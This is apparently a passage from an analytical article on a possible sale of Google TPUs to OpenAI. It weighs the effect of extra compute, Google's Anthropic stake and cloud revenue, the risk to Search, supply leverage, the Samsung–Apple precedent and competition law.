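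OpenAI could also put all the extra compute into research. In 2025 it used roughly half its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. If it split 12 gigawatts the same way and then added a gigawatt for research, its research compute would rise by a sixth, which is again about two months' growth.

Selling OpenAI only the inference version of the TPU wouldn't protect Gemini much, because OpenAI could serve ChatGPT from TPUs and move the GPUs that used to do that work to research. Google might still prefer to sell only that version for other reasons.

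The deal's effect on Google's position depends heavily on whether OpenAI's chips are extra production or come out of DeepMind's share. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI and DeepMind would each have 12 gigawatts. If a factory makes an extra gigawatt of TPUs for OpenAI, OpenAI ends up 8% ahead. If the gigawatt comes out of DeepMind's share, OpenAI has 13 and DeepMind 11, an 18% lead. The effect on Google's own supply could therefore shift the balance more than the boost to OpenAI. A gigawatt powers somewhat less than a million chips, roughly what Broadcom shipped in the third quarter.

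### Does more compute make better models?

More compute helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text fell roughly in proportion to

**compute^(−0.05)**

provided that developers also increased the size of the model and its training data sensibly. Doubling the compute reduces the error by about 3.4%, and adding 8% reduces it by only 0.4%. Small reductions in this error can bring noticeable new abilities, however, and the formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Developers now spend a lot of compute on that.

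The standings also show that having more compute doesn't guarantee a lead. Anthropic had roughly 70% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and led the Intelligence Index less than a year later. Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI still judged DeepMind to be behind both rivals in coding by AI agents. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic was catching up in compute during 2026 and outsiders don't know how much compute each company used for any one model. But it suggests that a single-digit percentage increase in compute would rarely decide who leads.

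Extra compute may matter more for sales than for model quality. A developer that can't serve all its customers has to limit usage or raise prices, and TPUs could let OpenAI avoid both. Even a model only as good as Gemini could win business if customers could use it as much as they wanted.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years. In *Dylan Patel* (2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he argues that the two companies can outbid others for chips because they earn more from each one. If he is right, refusing to sell would slow OpenAI only briefly, and Google would do better to collect some of the money OpenAI spends on chips. But Google is also one of the bidders, and it doesn't pay a rival's profit margin on TPUs.

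### How Google earns from its rivals

Google already makes money when some of its competitors do well. Its largest stake in a competitor is in Anthropic. After Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, Google owned 13.7% of the company, partly through $10 billion of shares it agreed to buy in a private sale alongside the listing, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The shares generally carry no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), so Google can't use them to direct the company.

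Lichtenberg (2026) calculated in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that the two companies' stakes in Anthropic were together worth more than $300 billion at the offer price. Google's share of that would be about $145 billion. According to Fortune, Anthropic's shares were about 45% above the offer price on 4 December. At that price, Google's stake would be worth roughly $210 billion.

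This stake in Anthropic gives Google another reason to hesitate over selling TPUs to OpenAI, since a sale that hurt Anthropic more than Gemini would still harm Google. Google might make a gross profit of about $10 billion on a one-gigawatt order. If OpenAI's extra capacity reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, Google's shares in Anthropic would also lose about $10 billion in value. Google could never measure this effect, because share prices often move that much for no clear reason, and the loss would be only on paper until Google sold the shares.

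Google has no known stake in OpenAI, but it will soon have another way to earn from OpenAI's models. Constantin reports that Google Cloud is due to offer the most capable ones, and that Amazon's cloud has a similar arrangement. When a cloud company hosts another developer's models, the two share the revenue, and the developer keeps less than it would from selling directly, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google hasn't published its share.

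Sales through cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If OpenAI did nearly as well, Google Cloud could earn a lot from customers who prefer GPT to Gemini. It could also keep some who would otherwise move their data to Amazon or Microsoft to be near OpenAI's models. But companies using Gemini on Google Cloud will find it easier to switch to GPT.

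How much Google loses when a Gemini customer leaves therefore depends on where they go:

| The customer switches to | What Google still earns |
|---|---|
| Claude, bought from Anthropic | A gain in the value of its stake, and more of Anthropic's spending on TPUs and cloud services |
| GPT, bought through Google Cloud | A share of what the customer pays |
| ChatGPT or GPT, bought from OpenAI | Nothing, unless OpenAI buys more TPUs to serve the customer |

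The cloud agreement might also explain some of OpenAI's interest in TPUs. If Google hosts GPT models, it could save money by running them on TPUs, but someone would have to adapt the models first. OpenAI's advertisement for a TPU engineer is as consistent with that work as with a plan to buy the chips. This is a guess, because neither company is known to have said which chips Google will use.

### The risk to Search

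Google has the most to lose in Search. The division that includes Search earns about $157 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. If it permanently lost 1% of that, Google would lose $1.6 billion a year, which would cancel out the $10 billion from a one-gigawatt order in a little over six years.

One gigawatt seems unlikely to do that much damage by itself. OpenAI already has enough compute to serve a billion people, and better answers to everyday questions depend only partly on larger models. People also choose a search engine out of habit, or because it came with their phone. But if a lack of chips is keeping OpenAI from releasing a free product, such as a shopping assistant with advertising, even a modest order could let it compete with Search a few months sooner.

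A larger order wouldn't change the comparison much, because at 3 gigawatts Google's profit and OpenAI's head start would both be about three times as large. The terms matter more, since a discount would reduce Google's profit without reducing the help to OpenAI.

### What influence would Google gain?

Google could put pressure on OpenAI by deciding whether it or Anthropic gets the first chips of a new generation, how much each pays, and how quickly Google's engineers fix a fault. Google would have most of this influence before OpenAI signed a contract, and some until the chips arrived. A careful contract would fix prices and delivery dates and penalize delays, though a shortage at TSMC could give Google a genuine excuse for late delivery.

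Google would have much less control after delivery, because it can't easily take back chips that OpenAI owns and runs in its own building. If it rented the chips out instead, it could decline to renew. OpenAI's dependence on Google would also be limited, because one gigawatt would be about 8% of OpenAI's planned capacity and it has several other chip suppliers.

Software would give Google more lasting influence, because TPUs depend on Google's compiler. OpenAI could keep running its existing models on the compiler version it already had, but a new kind of model might need changes that only Google could make. Google would have to use this influence discreetly, because Anthropic and Meta would notice if it treated a customer badly and might buy fewer TPUs.

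Google would also learn something about OpenAI's plans. Chip companies take orders a year or more ahead, so Google could estimate how fast OpenAI expects to grow from the size of its order, and get a hint of what it plans to do from its choice between training and inference chips. OpenAI engineers who report a slow program to Google might have to reveal a model's size and structure. Google could keep its TPU support staff separate from the Gemini team, and OpenAI would be wise to insist on it. If OpenAI got its TPUs through Oracle, Google would probably learn less.

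The deal would also give OpenAI influence over Google. If Google expanded production for OpenAI, it would want more orders, and OpenAI could ask for lower prices or particular features in return. Google would then have to consider a competitor's wishes when designing the chips it trains Gemini on.

### Samsung and Apple

The best-known relationship of this kind is between Samsung and Apple. Samsung made the main chip for the first iPhone in 2007 and later made processors that Apple designed itself, starting with the A4 in 2010. That same year, Samsung launched the Galaxy S, which became one of the iPhone's main competitors.

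Apple sued Samsung in April 2011 for copying its products, and a US jury awarded Apple about $1 billion the following year. Samsung kept making Apple's processors throughout the dispute. A South Korean newspaper reported in 2012 that Samsung had raised their price by 20%, but the report relied on an unnamed source, and another newspaper quoted a Samsung official denying it. There is no good evidence that Samsung used the supply of chips to hold back the iPhone.

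In 2011 a former Samsung manager testified at an American insider-trading trial that he had leaked confidential figures about Apple's orders of iPad screens to people advising investors. His testimony didn't show that Samsung's phone division, which competed with Apple, had used the figures.

Apple needed years to move production of its iPhone processors from Samsung to TSMC. TSMC began making them with the A8 in 2014, shared the A9 with Samsung in 2015, and has made all the main ones since the A10 in 2016. Engineers have to adapt a chip's layout to each factory's process, so Apple couldn't send the same plans to another manufacturer. Apple still buys from Samsung, which has supplied screens for many iPhones since 2017.

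Google can take encouragement from Samsung, which earned money from Apple for years while also becoming the largest seller of smartphones. But Google should also worry that OpenAI could use TPUs while it needs them and then move the work to its own Jalapeño chip, as Apple moved its chip orders from Samsung to TSMC. Those orders helped TSMC pay for new factories and become the leading chip manufacturer, ahead of Samsung.

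OpenAI would be less tied to Google than Apple was to Samsung, because Samsung was at first the only manufacturer of Apple's most important part. But OpenAI would be writing software for a chip that Google designs and can change, while Samsung only made chips to Apple's design. DeepMind also needs the TPUs that Google would be selling, whereas Samsung's phone business didn't depend on first use of the production lines that made Apple's chips.

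### Competition law

Competition authorities have worried about AI partnerships and access to chips for several years. In July 2024 the European Commission, the US Department of Justice, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned in a joint statement that a few companies might control key inputs such as specialised chips and computing power. In January 2025 FTC staff published a study of large cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that these deals could make it harder to switch suppliers and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the developers.

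Those concerns haven't generally led authorities to undo the deals. The British authority decided in November 2024 that Google's partnership with Anthropic didn't qualify for a merger investigation. In the American case over Google's search monopoly, the Department of Justice first proposed making Google sell its AI investments, then dropped the idea in March 2025. But the judge's decision that September restricted exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app, partly to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to AI.

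Selling TPUs to OpenAI would be easier to defend legally than refusing to. American law lets a company choose its customers, with narrow exceptions. European law can be stricter with dominant companies. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about Google's Android Auto system for cars, that a dominant company may break the law by shutting an app out of its platform, even if the app could survive without it. Google had opened that platform to other companies, and it has now opened its TPUs to outside buyers. But anyone bringing a similar case about TPUs would need to show that Google is dominant in the relevant market, and Nvidia is a much larger seller of AI chips.

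If the deal goes ahead, regulators would have more reason to look at its terms. They might ask whether Google charges OpenAI more than other customers, or whether the Gemini team can see OpenAI's orders. Constantin's article mentions no reaction from any competition authority, but it appeared only a day after the first report. There is still no published contract to examine.
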